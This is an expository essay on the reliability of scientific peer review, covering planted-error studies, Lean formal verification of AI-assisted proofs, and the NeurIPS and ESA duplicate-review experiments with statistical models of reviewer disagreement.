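Three reviewers together would find fewer errors if some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each of three errors and a 13% chance of catching each of the other six. A single reviewer still finds 2.58 on average, but three reviewers find only 4.9 between them, because they often catch the same easy ones. Missing the same hard errors is a form of shared error, and adding similar reviewers reduces it slowly. Schroter and colleagues warned editors in particular about errors concerning a study's context. A journal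 might catch more of these by sending the paper to someone with different training, such as a statistician.

Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first *BMJ* paper as 1.9 errors. If all reviewers had the same chance of finding any given error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.4. The extra variation must come from differences in skill or effort, or from some reviewers stopping early.

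Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones authors make themselves, but reviewers have also done poorly with real manuscripts. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials. Such gaps in reporting are not always mistakes in the research.

Computer science seems to have no planted-error experiment with human reviewers on the scale of the *BMJ* trial. The closest is SCIgen, a program that students wrote to generate nonsense computer science papers, some of which got into peer-reviewed publications. Submitting such papers tests whether anyone reads them at all. The duplicate reviews at NeurIPS are more informative, since one committee sometimes caught a false proof that the other had missed, but they can't show how many errors both committees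 missed.

### Missing tests and costly tests

Reviewers miss errors for two reasons. The first is that some errors have no exact test. For example, nobody has a procedure for deciding whether an experiment's comparison was fair, and another week of review would not produce one. The second is that some tests take more hours than the reviewer will spend.

Mathematics in conference papers mostly falls in the second group. An expert can check a proof line by line, but a NeurIPS reviewer with several papers and a regular job may not have time. On the 2014 confidence scale, a reviewer who hadn't carefully checked the mathematics could honestly choose the middle level, 3 out of 5, and still help decide whether to accept a paper whose main claim was a theorem.

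Reviewers leave some checks undone even though they take almost no effort. In psychology, a *p*-value (the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect) can usually be calculated from other numbers printed beside it. For example, a *t* statistic of 2.00 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided *p* of 0.055, so an article that reports it as below 0.05 contains an error. A program can check this in a fraction of a second. Yet *The present and future of peer review* cites research that found errors in 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals. Reviewers had presumably accepted these results without checking them.

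The Kepler conjecture, a claim from 1611 about the densest way to stack spheres, is at the other extreme. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees, who worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The question had a right answer, and the referees had the expertise and put in the effort, but the proof was too long for people to check completely. Hales then led a project to write it in a formal language that a computer could check. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 years of human work.

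### What a proof checker checks

Mathematicians now mostly use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. They write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and a core program called the *kernel* checks each step. They can also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean has already checked.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an extreme test of peer review. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than any referee could read. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified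 the proof as correct on four grounds.

The first was that the formal statement is the right one, which only people can judge. They had a head start, because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, when nobody had a proof to fit it to. In ordinary notation it reads:

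if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The negative even numbers are zeros that mathematicians have long known about, and the hypothesis concerns the other zeros. The statement excludes s = 1 because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has no true value at 1, so Lean assigns an arbitrary one. A number theorist can read this line and the definitions behind it without opening Alpöge's files.

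Computers could handle the other three. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. The separate checkers mattered because Lean's own kernel had contained a bug earlier in 2026 that could have let a false proof through. A checker that other people wrote in another language is unlikely to have the same bug. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent.

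Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the code. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and reached the same result. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

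Reviewers of the same research paper, by comparison, have a single-reviewer reliability of about a third. The checkers' agreement is also evidence of validity, because each applied the rules that define a correct proof.

On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil (2026) posted *Hurried Announcement*, which presented a proposed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert whose judgment Vakil trusts, had studied it for months and given extensive feedback. Vakil could still report only that it was "so far looking good", and he asked readers to check it and put it into a formal language. Comparing this review with the checking of the Lean proof is a little unfair to Conrad, because formal proof moves much of the work of checking from the reviewer to the author, and Alpöge and Claude had already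 written out every step in Lean before anyone else saw their proof.

### When the formal statement is wrong or missing

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of a misleading formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

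The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An author could add a condition that no number satisfies, such as a being a whole number strictly between 0 and 1. The statement would then be true only because it applies to no numbers, and a valid proof of it would establish nothing about Fermat's theorem.

Such mistakes are easy to find when the statement is one line long, but some statements are enormous. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. The definitions behind the statement take up around 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and could not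 have been proved. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a list with extra entries could still cover every group.

On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them less than a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with code for the proof checker Lean, which would catch a sign error that a tired reader could easily miss.

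The three withdrawals out of 722 count only the mistakes that someone found within a day, so they don't give an error rate. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Lean had not necessarily checked their main results. Buzzard notes in his Xena post that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI had never claimed it did. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically run all the necessary tests on the collection, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

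### Cheaper checking and the question of importance

AI has made formal proof much faster. Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days in 2026, compared with 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory while checking the Fermat proof, so he finished on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary papers need much less computing power. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor gives instructions that he says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. A conference could ask people submitting theory papers to do this, and its reviewers would then need to read only the formal statements and definitions.

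This would make a laborious test easier, but it wouldn't help where no test exists. Many machine learning papers rest on experiments, and Lean can't establish that the comparisons were fair or that the data represent the real world. A formal proof can also lack an explanation that mathematicians can follow. The day after the certification, Rubinstein was still using AI to help draft a readable account of the Riemann proof. The 265-page second version, dated November 22, rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright, because the full argument exists only in Lean.

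Lean also cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Mathematicians had spent more than a century and a half trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had already established its importance, so referees did not have to judge that. In a typical conference paper, the researchers choose the question as well as the answer. Even with a certificate that every line is correct, reviewers would still have to decide whether the question was a good one.

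## The conferences that reviewed the same papers twice

Conferences leave that decision to committees, and the most direct way to test a committee is to give the same papers to a second one. Computer scientists have published results from three such tests, at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021 and at the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA) in 2018.

### NeurIPS 2014

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions, about 10%, for double review. Lawrence's slides, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, report 1,474 reviewers and 92 area chairs. Cortes and Lawrence split the reviewers into two groups at random, and split the area chairs by hand so that both groups had expertise in every subject. Each group acted as a separate committee, and only the 170 papers went to both.

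Researchers whose papers went to both committees knew about the experiment because they had to answer two sets of reviews. They had little reason to object, since NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Reviewers didn't know which papers were duplicates, but area chairs did. Cortes and Lawrence told the area chairs not to give the duplicates special treatment but could not rule out that some did. The committees accepted about 26% of the duplicates, compared with 23% of the other papers, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

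Before the results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median forecast on SciCast, a public forecasting site, was around 30%. Four papers dropped out before the end. The decisions on the other 166 were:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

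The *inconsistency* is the share of all twice-reviewed papers that one committee accepted and the other rejected. It was 43 out of 166, or 25.9%, close to what people had predicted.

A different way of counting the 43 papers on which the committees disagreed drew more attention. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted. The *arbitrariness*, the share of one committee's accepted papers that another independent committee rejects, was therefore about 49.5%. About half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. Arbitrariness is higher than inconsistency because it leaves out the 101 papers that both committees rejected.

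Both numbers need to be compared with a *random baseline*, the value expected if the committees accepted papers at random at the same rate. If each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers at random, the two will disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, and each will reject 1 − *a* of the papers the other accepts. The 2014 committees accepted 26.2% of the 166 papers on average, which gives baselines of 38.7% for inconsistency and 74% for arbitrariness. By either measure, they disagreed about two-thirds as often as they would have by choosing at random.

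The arbitrariness figure is imprecise because each committee accepted so few of the duplicates. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would accept 51% of the first one's papers, plus or minus 13 percentage points. Arbitrariness could therefore be anywhere from 36% to 62%, which is still clearly below what a lottery would produce.

### Why early accounts said 57% or 60%

Much of the early discussion of the results relied on the inconsistency figure and a guess at how many papers each committee had accepted. Eric Price, a computer scientist who had attended the conference, wrote about the results on a research blog within days of their release. Each committee aimed to accept 22.5% of its 166 papers, or 37 to 38 papers. Price divided the 43 papers on which the committees disagreed into 21 accepted by one and 22 by the other. He calculated that each committee had rejected about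 57% of the papers the other had accepted (21/37 or 22/38), with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 75%.

In a post for Communications of the ACM, the machine learning researcher John Langford calculated that each committee would have rejected about 60% of the papers the other accepted, and proposed calling this share "arbitrariness". Langford used an acceptance rate of 22% and a disagreement between the committees on 26% of the papers. Each committee would then have accepted 13% of all the papers while the other rejected them, and 13/22 is 59%.

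The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the committees accepted more of the duplicated papers than their target called for. Dividing the same split decisions by the 43 and 44 papers they actually accepted, instead of by 37 and 38, gives 49.5%. All three figures fall within the experiment's margin of error. But the higher one stayed in use for years. Hannah Bast, who ran the ESA experiment, still gave the 2014 overlap as 43% in a Communications of the ACM article written about two years after ESA.

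### NeurIPS 2021

By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, to 9,122, and that year's four program chairs repeated the experiment, this time paper by paper instead of dividing the whole conference in two. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues), a first report on the results, describes the method. The chairs chose 10% of the papers at random and assigned each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. The conference software then copied each of these papers and split its area chairs and reviewers at random between the two versions.

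The area chairs for the two copies reported to different senior area chairs, and the software barred anyone added later to one copy's committee from reviewing the other copy. None of the committees knew their paper had a duplicate, which removed a weakness of the 2014 design. Authors learned about the duplicate just before they received their reviews, and the chairs asked them to keep it confidential and answer each set of reviews independently.

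When the first reviews came out, 882 duplicated papers were still under review. Both committees accepted 99 of them, and exactly one committee accepted another 203. The inconsistency, or share of papers on which the committees disagreed, was 23.0%, compared with 35.1% for random decisions. The arbitrariness, or share of one committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept, averaged 50.6%, compared with 77% for random decisions.

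Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that the 2021 numbers are easy to confuse with those from 2014. The figure 50.6% appears in both years, but in 2014 it was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted, while in 2021 it was the share that the other committee rejected.

The drop in inconsistency from 25.9% in 2014 to 23.0% in 2021 comes from a difference in how papers were counted. The 2021 total includes 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews, and these count as agreement, whereas Cortes and Lawrence left out papers that never finished the process. Without the withdrawn papers, Huang calculates an inconsistency of 26.6% for 2021, almost the same as in 2014. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that the conference's growth had made its decisions more or less noisy, although the 2014 experiment was too small to rule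 out a moderate change.

As in 2014, NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, but this time not if someone had found a fatal flaw. Because of such flaws, NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had recommended. In two other cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and NeurIPS eventually accepted both papers.

### Disagreement about the best papers

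NeurIPS chooses a few accepted papers for talks, called orals, and a few more for shorter presentations, called spotlights. In 2021 one set of committees chose 29 of the duplicated papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Drawing both lists at random from all 882 duplicated papers would have produced about one match. More than half of the papers that one set chose as spotlights were not accepted by the other (13 of 25 in one direction, 13 of 23 in the other).

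Choosing which papers to highlight may have added noise beyond that in the reviews. If each committee had picked the papers with the highest average scores, the two lists would have shared about a quarter of their papers instead of a tenth, according to a graph from the experiment, which *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) used to calibrate a simulation. The lists are so short that the difference is only about four papers.

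### Why the committees differed

After the decisions, the 2021 chairs showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of split papers what the other committee had written, and asked them to explain the difference. They received answers about 99 of the 203 papers, but from both committees for only 18. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said the paper was a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. The people who answered may have been more careful reviewers than average, which could partly explain why so few changed their minds.

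Area chairs had also marked some decisions as tentative at the time. Inconsistency falls from 23.0% to 16.0% if we don't count splits where one committee had marked its decision as open to change in the other's direction. The 16.0% shouldn't be compared with the 35.1% baseline, because committees that decided at random would also have some tentative decisions, and the same adjustment would lower their inconsistency too. Some of the marks were also out of date. Nine rejected papers were still marked "can be bumped down", apparently because area chairs had changed the decision without changing the mark.

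The reviews show that the two committees often noticed different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, analyzed the public reviews of the 298 duplicated papers that NeurIPS accepted. They used a language model to break 2,319 reviews into points and match those that made the same criticism or gave the same praise. Only 34.3% of reviewers' points also came up in the other committee's reviews, and 11.9% came up in essentially the same form. The overlap was greater for general judgments, such as calling a method incremental (40.4%), than for specific points that someone could check in the paper (30.9%).

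A paper's reviewers, usually seven or eight across both committees, raised 27 distinct issues on average, and 81% of issues were each raised by only one reviewer. Liu and colleagues estimated how many issues more reviewers would have added, with ecologists' method for estimating the number of unseen species from how many have been seen only once or twice. Their total was about 90 issues for a typical paper. On average, one committee raised 18% of the estimated total. Two committees can therefore reach different decisions without contradicting each other on any issue, because each weighs a different list of strengths and weaknesses.

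The overlap may be higher for ordinary submissions, since the committees had disagreed on two-thirds of these 298 papers. The language model may also have missed some matches.

Liu and colleagues then examined which issues the area chairs repeated in their decision notes. Area chairs repeated 5.7% of the issues that one reviewer had raised, 27.1% of those that two had raised and 56.5% of those that three or more had raised. They were as likely to repeat issues that the paper's text contradicted as issues it supported. Liu and colleagues conclude that area chairs filter by consensus and not by truth, but the evidence that they don't filter by truth is weak, because the study checked the criticisms against the final version of each paper, not the version the reviewers had read. If a reviewer correctly complained about a missing experiment and the paper's authors then added it, the criticism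 would count as false.

### Uneven effort by authors

The most serious limitation of the 2021 experiment is that some authors didn't treat the two copies equally. A few told the chairs that they would write a detailed reply only for the copy with better scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the higher-scoring copy. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the 7,883 papers outside the experiment, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

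If uneven effort caused the whole gap, the duplicated papers lost about 55 acceptances because of it. In the most extreme case, every one of these would have turned a split decision into a joint acceptance, and arbitrariness would have been about a third instead of a half. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the lost acceptances would have gone to papers that the other committee rejected, creating new splits. The 2014 results also suggest a smaller effect, because duplicated papers did slightly better than other papers that year and arbitrariness was still about half.

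### What the scores reveal about single reviewers

The experiments also let us check the reliability of individual NeurIPS reviewers, which had looked unusually high. Cortes and Lawrence's corrected estimate of that reliability for 2014 was 0.50. If that estimate is right, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the average scores of two independent committees with three reviewers each. The observed correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065.

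The correlation of 0.55 is between average scores, and it implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29. Cortes and Lawrence considered it consistent with their estimate of 0.50, but that estimate is the correlation to expect between two individual reviewers. The correlation in 2021 was 0.586, which Huang converts to 0.32 if each committee had three reviewers and 0.26 if it had four, the more common number that year. NeurIPS reviewers thus seem to agree about as much as journal and grant reviewers do.

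The earlier estimate was probably too high because reviewers of the same paper read each other's comments and adjust their scores. A model fitted to these scores treats the resulting agreement as a property of the paper, as Huang notes about similar data from ICLR. A second committee doesn't share this agreement because it wasn't part of the discussion.

The 2014 committees agreed even less about importance. Reviewers also answered a question about whether each paper could have a major impact, and the correlation between the two committees' average answers was 0.27.

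### ESA 2018

Bast chaired the more practical of ESA's two tracks, which had only 51 submissions, so both 12-member committees could review every paper. Bast's slides, *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (2019), show that the committees were matched on gender, seniority, continent and research topic. Most papers got three reviews from each committee, with scores from −2 to +2, and a paper needed at least one +2 to be accepted.

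Each committee accepted 11 papers, and seven of these were the same. The committees therefore disagreed on eight papers, an inconsistency of 15.7%. Each rejected four of the 11 papers the other accepted, an arbitrariness of 36%. Bast's article in Communications of the ACM gives the overlap as 58%, which is the seven shared papers divided by 12, the number of acceptances allowed by the target rate of 24%.

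The committees agreed very well about the worst papers. Bast defined a clear reject as a paper with at least one −2 and no positive scores. One committee had 20 clear rejects and the other had 17, and neither considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects.

The committees agreed much less about the best papers. Nine papers were clear accepts, meaning that every reviewer on at least one committee gave them +2. The other committee rejected four of the nine, and only two were clear accepts for both committees. The committees strongly disagreed about only one paper. All of one committee's reviewers praised its strong results, while the other committee doubted that the results meant much.

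Bast also went through 306 reviews to see what the reviewers had based their decisions on. They mentioned the quality of the results in 263, the writing in 202, the evaluation in 181 and correctness in only 18.

Bast thinks ESA's level of agreement is about the most a computer science conference can expect. The community is fairly close-knit, the committees followed the same written procedure, and Bast reminded members who didn't reply during discussions. But the sample is so small that one more shared paper would have lowered arbitrariness by nine percentage points, so the results don't show that small conferences are more consistent than large ones.

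| | NeurIPS 2014 | ESA 2018 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 51 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 7 | 99 |
| Accepted by one | 43 | 8 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 36 | 580 |
| Inconsistency (random baseline) | 25.9% (38.7%) | 15.7% (33.8%) | 23.0% (35.1%) |
| Arbitrariness (random baseline) | 49.5% (74%) | 36% (78%) | 50.6% (77%) |

### Since 2021

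No conference appears to have repeated the experiment between 2022 and 2026. In October 2026, Huang described the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements, overlooking ESA. Arbuzov and colleagues still relied on those two for the simulation they published a month later. Meanwhile, NeurIPS submissions more than tripled, from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026.

Huang tried to fill the gap by estimating disagreement from the public scores of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. For each paper that received a decision, a statistical model simulated two committees. They disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the years. The method seems to understate disagreement. When Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it estimated that committees would disagree on 21.9% of papers, but the real committees disagreed on 26.6%. Making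 the simulated reviewers much noisier raised the estimate to 25.6%, so real reviewers may be less reliable than the model assumed.

A new experiment would add little to reviewers' work. Arbuzov and colleagues assume three reviews per paper and two hours per review, which comes to about 184,000 hours for NeurIPS 2026. Duplicating a tenth of the papers would add about 18,000 hours. But the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of duplicated papers, not their share of the conference. Duplicating 882 papers, as in 2021, would add about 5,300 hours, or 3%, to the total.

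## How noisy scores become arbitrary decisions

In both NeurIPS experiments, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.6, yet each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Both results reflect the same amount of noise. The decisions seem less consistent than the scores because a cutoff separates accepted papers from rejected ones.

### From a score to a chance of acceptance

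NeurIPS has modeled its reviewers' scores since at least 2002, when John Platt built a model to correct for harsh and generous reviewers. *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014) describes the 2014 version, which treats each score as the sum of the paper's underlying quality, how harsh or generous the reviewer usually is, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. Most reviewers scored only about four papers, too few to estimate each of these values separately. The model therefore assumes that each part follows a bell curve and estimates the width of each curve.

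The three fitted variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Without the offset, which is the 0.24, the two remaining parts are almost equal, so Cortes and Lawrence call a score 50% subjective. They mean a single reviewer's score, not that half of all decisions are random. The "subjective" half includes haste and misreading as well as taste.

Suppose a paper's latent quality is 1 point above that of the average submission. Two committees of three reviewers can reach opposite decisions on it without any reviewer doing anything unusual. After correction for reviewers' offsets, averages of three scores have a variance of 1.28 + 1.27/3, or 1.70, so a conference that accepts the top 23% sets its cutoff about 0.96 points above average. If the first committee's opinions add −1.0, +0.9 and −1.4 to the paper's quality, it ends up 0.5 points above average and is rejected. If the second committee's opinions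 add +0.4, +1.1 and −0.6, it ends up 1.3 points above average and is accepted.

Without noise, peer review would accept every paper above the quality cutoff and reject the rest. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) shows that with noise, the chance of acceptance rises gradually with quality, along an S-shaped curve, and that more noise widens the range of quality in which a paper's outcome is uncertain. With the 2014 variances, the chance of acceptance is 7% for a paper of average quality, 50% for a paper exactly at the cutoff, and 94% for a paper 2 points above average.

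### Two committees and one cutoff

The same model predicts how many papers two committees will both accept, using only the acceptance rate and the correlation between the committees' average scores. In 2021 Beygelzimer and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.575 for initial scores and 0.586 for final ones, so 0.58 is a reasonable value. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers.

Put both sets of averages on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a bell curve, 22.7% of papers score above 0.749, so that is the cutoff, *c*. If *a* is the acceptance rate and ρ the correlation, the share of papers above the cutoff for both committees is

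P(both accept) = *a*² + (1/2π) ∫₀^ρ exp(−*c*²/(1 + *r*)) / √(1 − *r*²) d*r*

The term *a*², here 0.052, is the share of papers that two lotteries would both accept. The integral adds 0.064 for the correlation, which brings the total to 0.115. Dividing by the acceptance rate of 0.227 gives an overlap of 51%, and the real overlap was 49%.

Only 3.1% of the duplicated papers became orals or spotlights. At that rate the cutoff rises to 1.866, the lottery term falls to 0.001 and the integral falls to 0.007. The total is 0.0078, and dividing it by 0.031 gives an overlap of 25%. The model therefore predicts about seven shared papers out of 882, but the real lists shared three. If the model were right, three or fewer would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. But the senior committee members who chose the orals and spotlights also considered things that scores don't measure, such as interest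 to a broad audience, so the model may not fit that choice.

Overlap falls as selectivity rises because a high score is partly good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to a second committee. At a 22.7% acceptance rate, the average accepted paper scores 1.33 on the standardized scale. A second committee will on average give it 0.58 × 1.33, or 0.77, barely above the cutoff of 0.749. At a 3.1% acceptance rate, the average accepted paper scores 2.26, and a second committee will on average give it 1.31, well below the cutoff of 1.866.

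Beygelzimer and colleagues tested other thresholds using the area chairs' notes on which decisions could go the other way. The table compares their results with the model's.

| Acceptance rate | Arbitrariness in the model | Observed in 2021 | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.4% (borderline rejections moved up) | 40% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual decisions) | 49% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% (borderline acceptances moved down) | 55% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
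| 3.1% (orals and spotlights only) | 75% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

Part of the rise in arbitrariness would occur in a lottery too, but the committees' advantage over a lottery also shrinks as selection tightens. Their arbitrariness was 35% below the lottery's at the actual threshold and only 8% below it for orals and spotlights. Inconsistency, however, falls to 5.8% for orals and spotlights, because both committees reject nearly everything. A conference that became more selective could therefore report fewer split decisions while its list of accepted papers became more arbitrary.

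### Why the 2014 model promised more agreement

The fitted variances for 2014 imply a correlation of 0.75 between the two committees' average scores, well above the measured 0.55. In a simulation by Cortes and Lawrence, where scores were half objective and half subjective, two committees shared about 63% of their accepted papers. The real committees shared about 50%.

The bell-curve calculation reproduces the gap. At the acceptance rate of the 166 duplicated papers, a correlation of 0.75 predicts that both committees would accept 28 papers, and a correlation of 0.55 predicts 23. The actual number was 22. Lawrence's 2024 slides, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, still present the measured correlation as support for the 50% figure, even though that figure is for one reviewer and the correlation is for averages of about three.

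Chance is an unlikely explanation. An overlap of 63% is just inside the 2014 margin of error, but a correlation of 0.75 is more than three standard errors above the one measured in 2014. The much larger 2021 experiment also found nearly the same correlation as the 2014 one.

A better explanation is that the model counted agreement within each committee as part of the paper's quality. As a rough estimate, if the average of three reviewers' scores has a variance of 1.70 and the two committees' averages correlate at 0.55, the averages share a variance of 0.55 × 1.70, or 0.94. The model attributes a variance of 1.28 to the paper, so the remaining 0.34 would be specific to one committee, and about a quarter of the "objective quality" would disappear with different reviewers.

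Data from 2016 suggest that discussion among reviewers could explain only part of this agreement. Shah and colleagues found that only 1,193 of the 12,154 scores submitted before the authors' replies changed afterward, and the average change was less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. On 842 papers, no reviewer took part in the discussion. Discussion could still matter a good deal if the changed scores were mostly outliers, and reviewers may have behaved differently in 2014.

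Members of a committee may also agree with each other because of how conferences choose them. In 2016 the area chair picked one reviewer for each paper by hand and could replace others. An area chair who tends to choose people with similar views would create agreement before anyone read the paper.

Huang found the same gap with the model of ICLR scores and closed most of it by making the final decisions partly random, which raised the predicted inconsistency for NeurIPS 2021 from 21.9% to 25.7%. Area chairs surely add some noise, but in the NeurIPS data, the measured correlation between committees accounts for the overlap without any extra noise at the decision stage. Huang's random decisions may therefore be compensating for reviewer agreement that the model wrongly counts as quality.

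### Different models that fit the same decisions

In 2014, Price proposed simpler models than the bell curve. In one, committees reliably reject half of the submissions and flip a coin for each of the others. In the "messy middle" model, committees also reliably accept a few excellent papers, and chance decides only the papers in between. Price fitted these models to an assumed acceptance rate of 22.5%. The table shows them refitted to the real decisions.

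| Model | Certain rejections | Certain acceptances | All other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 48% | none | 51% chance of acceptance |
| Lottery with certain acceptances | none | 10.5% | 17.5% chance |
| Messy middle (one of many versions) | 41% | 5% | 39% chance |
| Bell curve | none | none | chance rises with quality; correlation 0.53 |

All four models fit the results perfectly. If we treat the two committees as interchangeable, the experiment gives only two independent numbers, the acceptance rate and the share of papers that both committees accepted. Any reasonable model with two adjustable numbers can match them. But the models differ on how often an outstanding paper gets rejected, which is what authors most want to know. It happens about half the time under the coin-flip model and never under the lottery with certain acceptances.

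At ESA, neither committee considered accepting any of the other's clear rejects, which suggests that some submissions have almost no chance. Papers that are certain to be accepted are harder to find. In 2021, the two sets of committees chose papers for orals or spotlights 54 times, and in 26 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. That is close to the half that the coin-flip model predicts and well above the quarter that the bell curve predicts. However, the other committee accepted all six papers that were chosen as orals.

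Shah and colleagues looked for a messy middle in ordinary review scores. They took pairs of papers that the same two reviewers had read and checked whether the reviewers preferred the same one. They then ranked papers by average score and searched for the widest band in which reviewers agreed no more than 51% of the time. In 2015 the band covered 45% of submissions. In 2016 it covered the top 30% rather than the middle.

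Noisy bell-curve scores could produce a similar band. Papers within it have similar average scores, so when one reviewer scores a paper above its average, the others must have scored it lower on average. Selecting papers by average score therefore lowers measured agreement, even if the reviewers can tell the papers apart. The method also accepts bands with as few as 100 comparisons, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

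In a second test, Shah and colleagues repeatedly redrew each paper's reviewers at random from the people who had reviewed it. Many of the orals and the rejected papers got the same verdict almost every time, while a notable share of the other accepted papers had close to even odds of acceptance. This method probably makes the orals look safer than they were, because a paper that happened to get several enthusiastic reviewers will keep drawing the same ones.

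François (2015), in *Arbitrariness of peer review*, treated the coin-flip model more formally. A share *x* of papers meets basic quality criteria, and committees accept each of these with probability *y*, so the acceptance rate is *xy* and the arbitrariness is 1 − *y*. François estimated that 56% of submissions met the criteria, with a 95% interval from 34% to 83%, using an acceptance rate of 22.5% and the arbitrariness of about 60% that Langford had published in *Communications of the ACM*. The actual decisions put that share at 52%. François also tried a larger model in which a small group of papers is certain to be accepted, but the data favored it by a factor of only 1.31, which he called "barely worth mentioning".

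François concluded that NeurIPS should accept about 56% of submissions, which would bring arbitrariness close to zero. That advice depends heavily on the model. Under the bell curve fitted to the same decisions, accepting 56% would still leave an arbitrariness of about 28%, because moving the cutoff only changes which papers are near it. The papers above François's cutoff are just those that, under François's model, committees don't always reject. The data don't show that these papers meet any quality criteria.

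### How many selections are mistaken

A second committee's rejection doesn't prove that the first committee was wrong to accept. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, calculate the error rate directly, assuming that reviewers' scores are valid. If a funder selects *k* proposals, the error rate is the share of those proposals that are not among the *k* with the highest latent quality.

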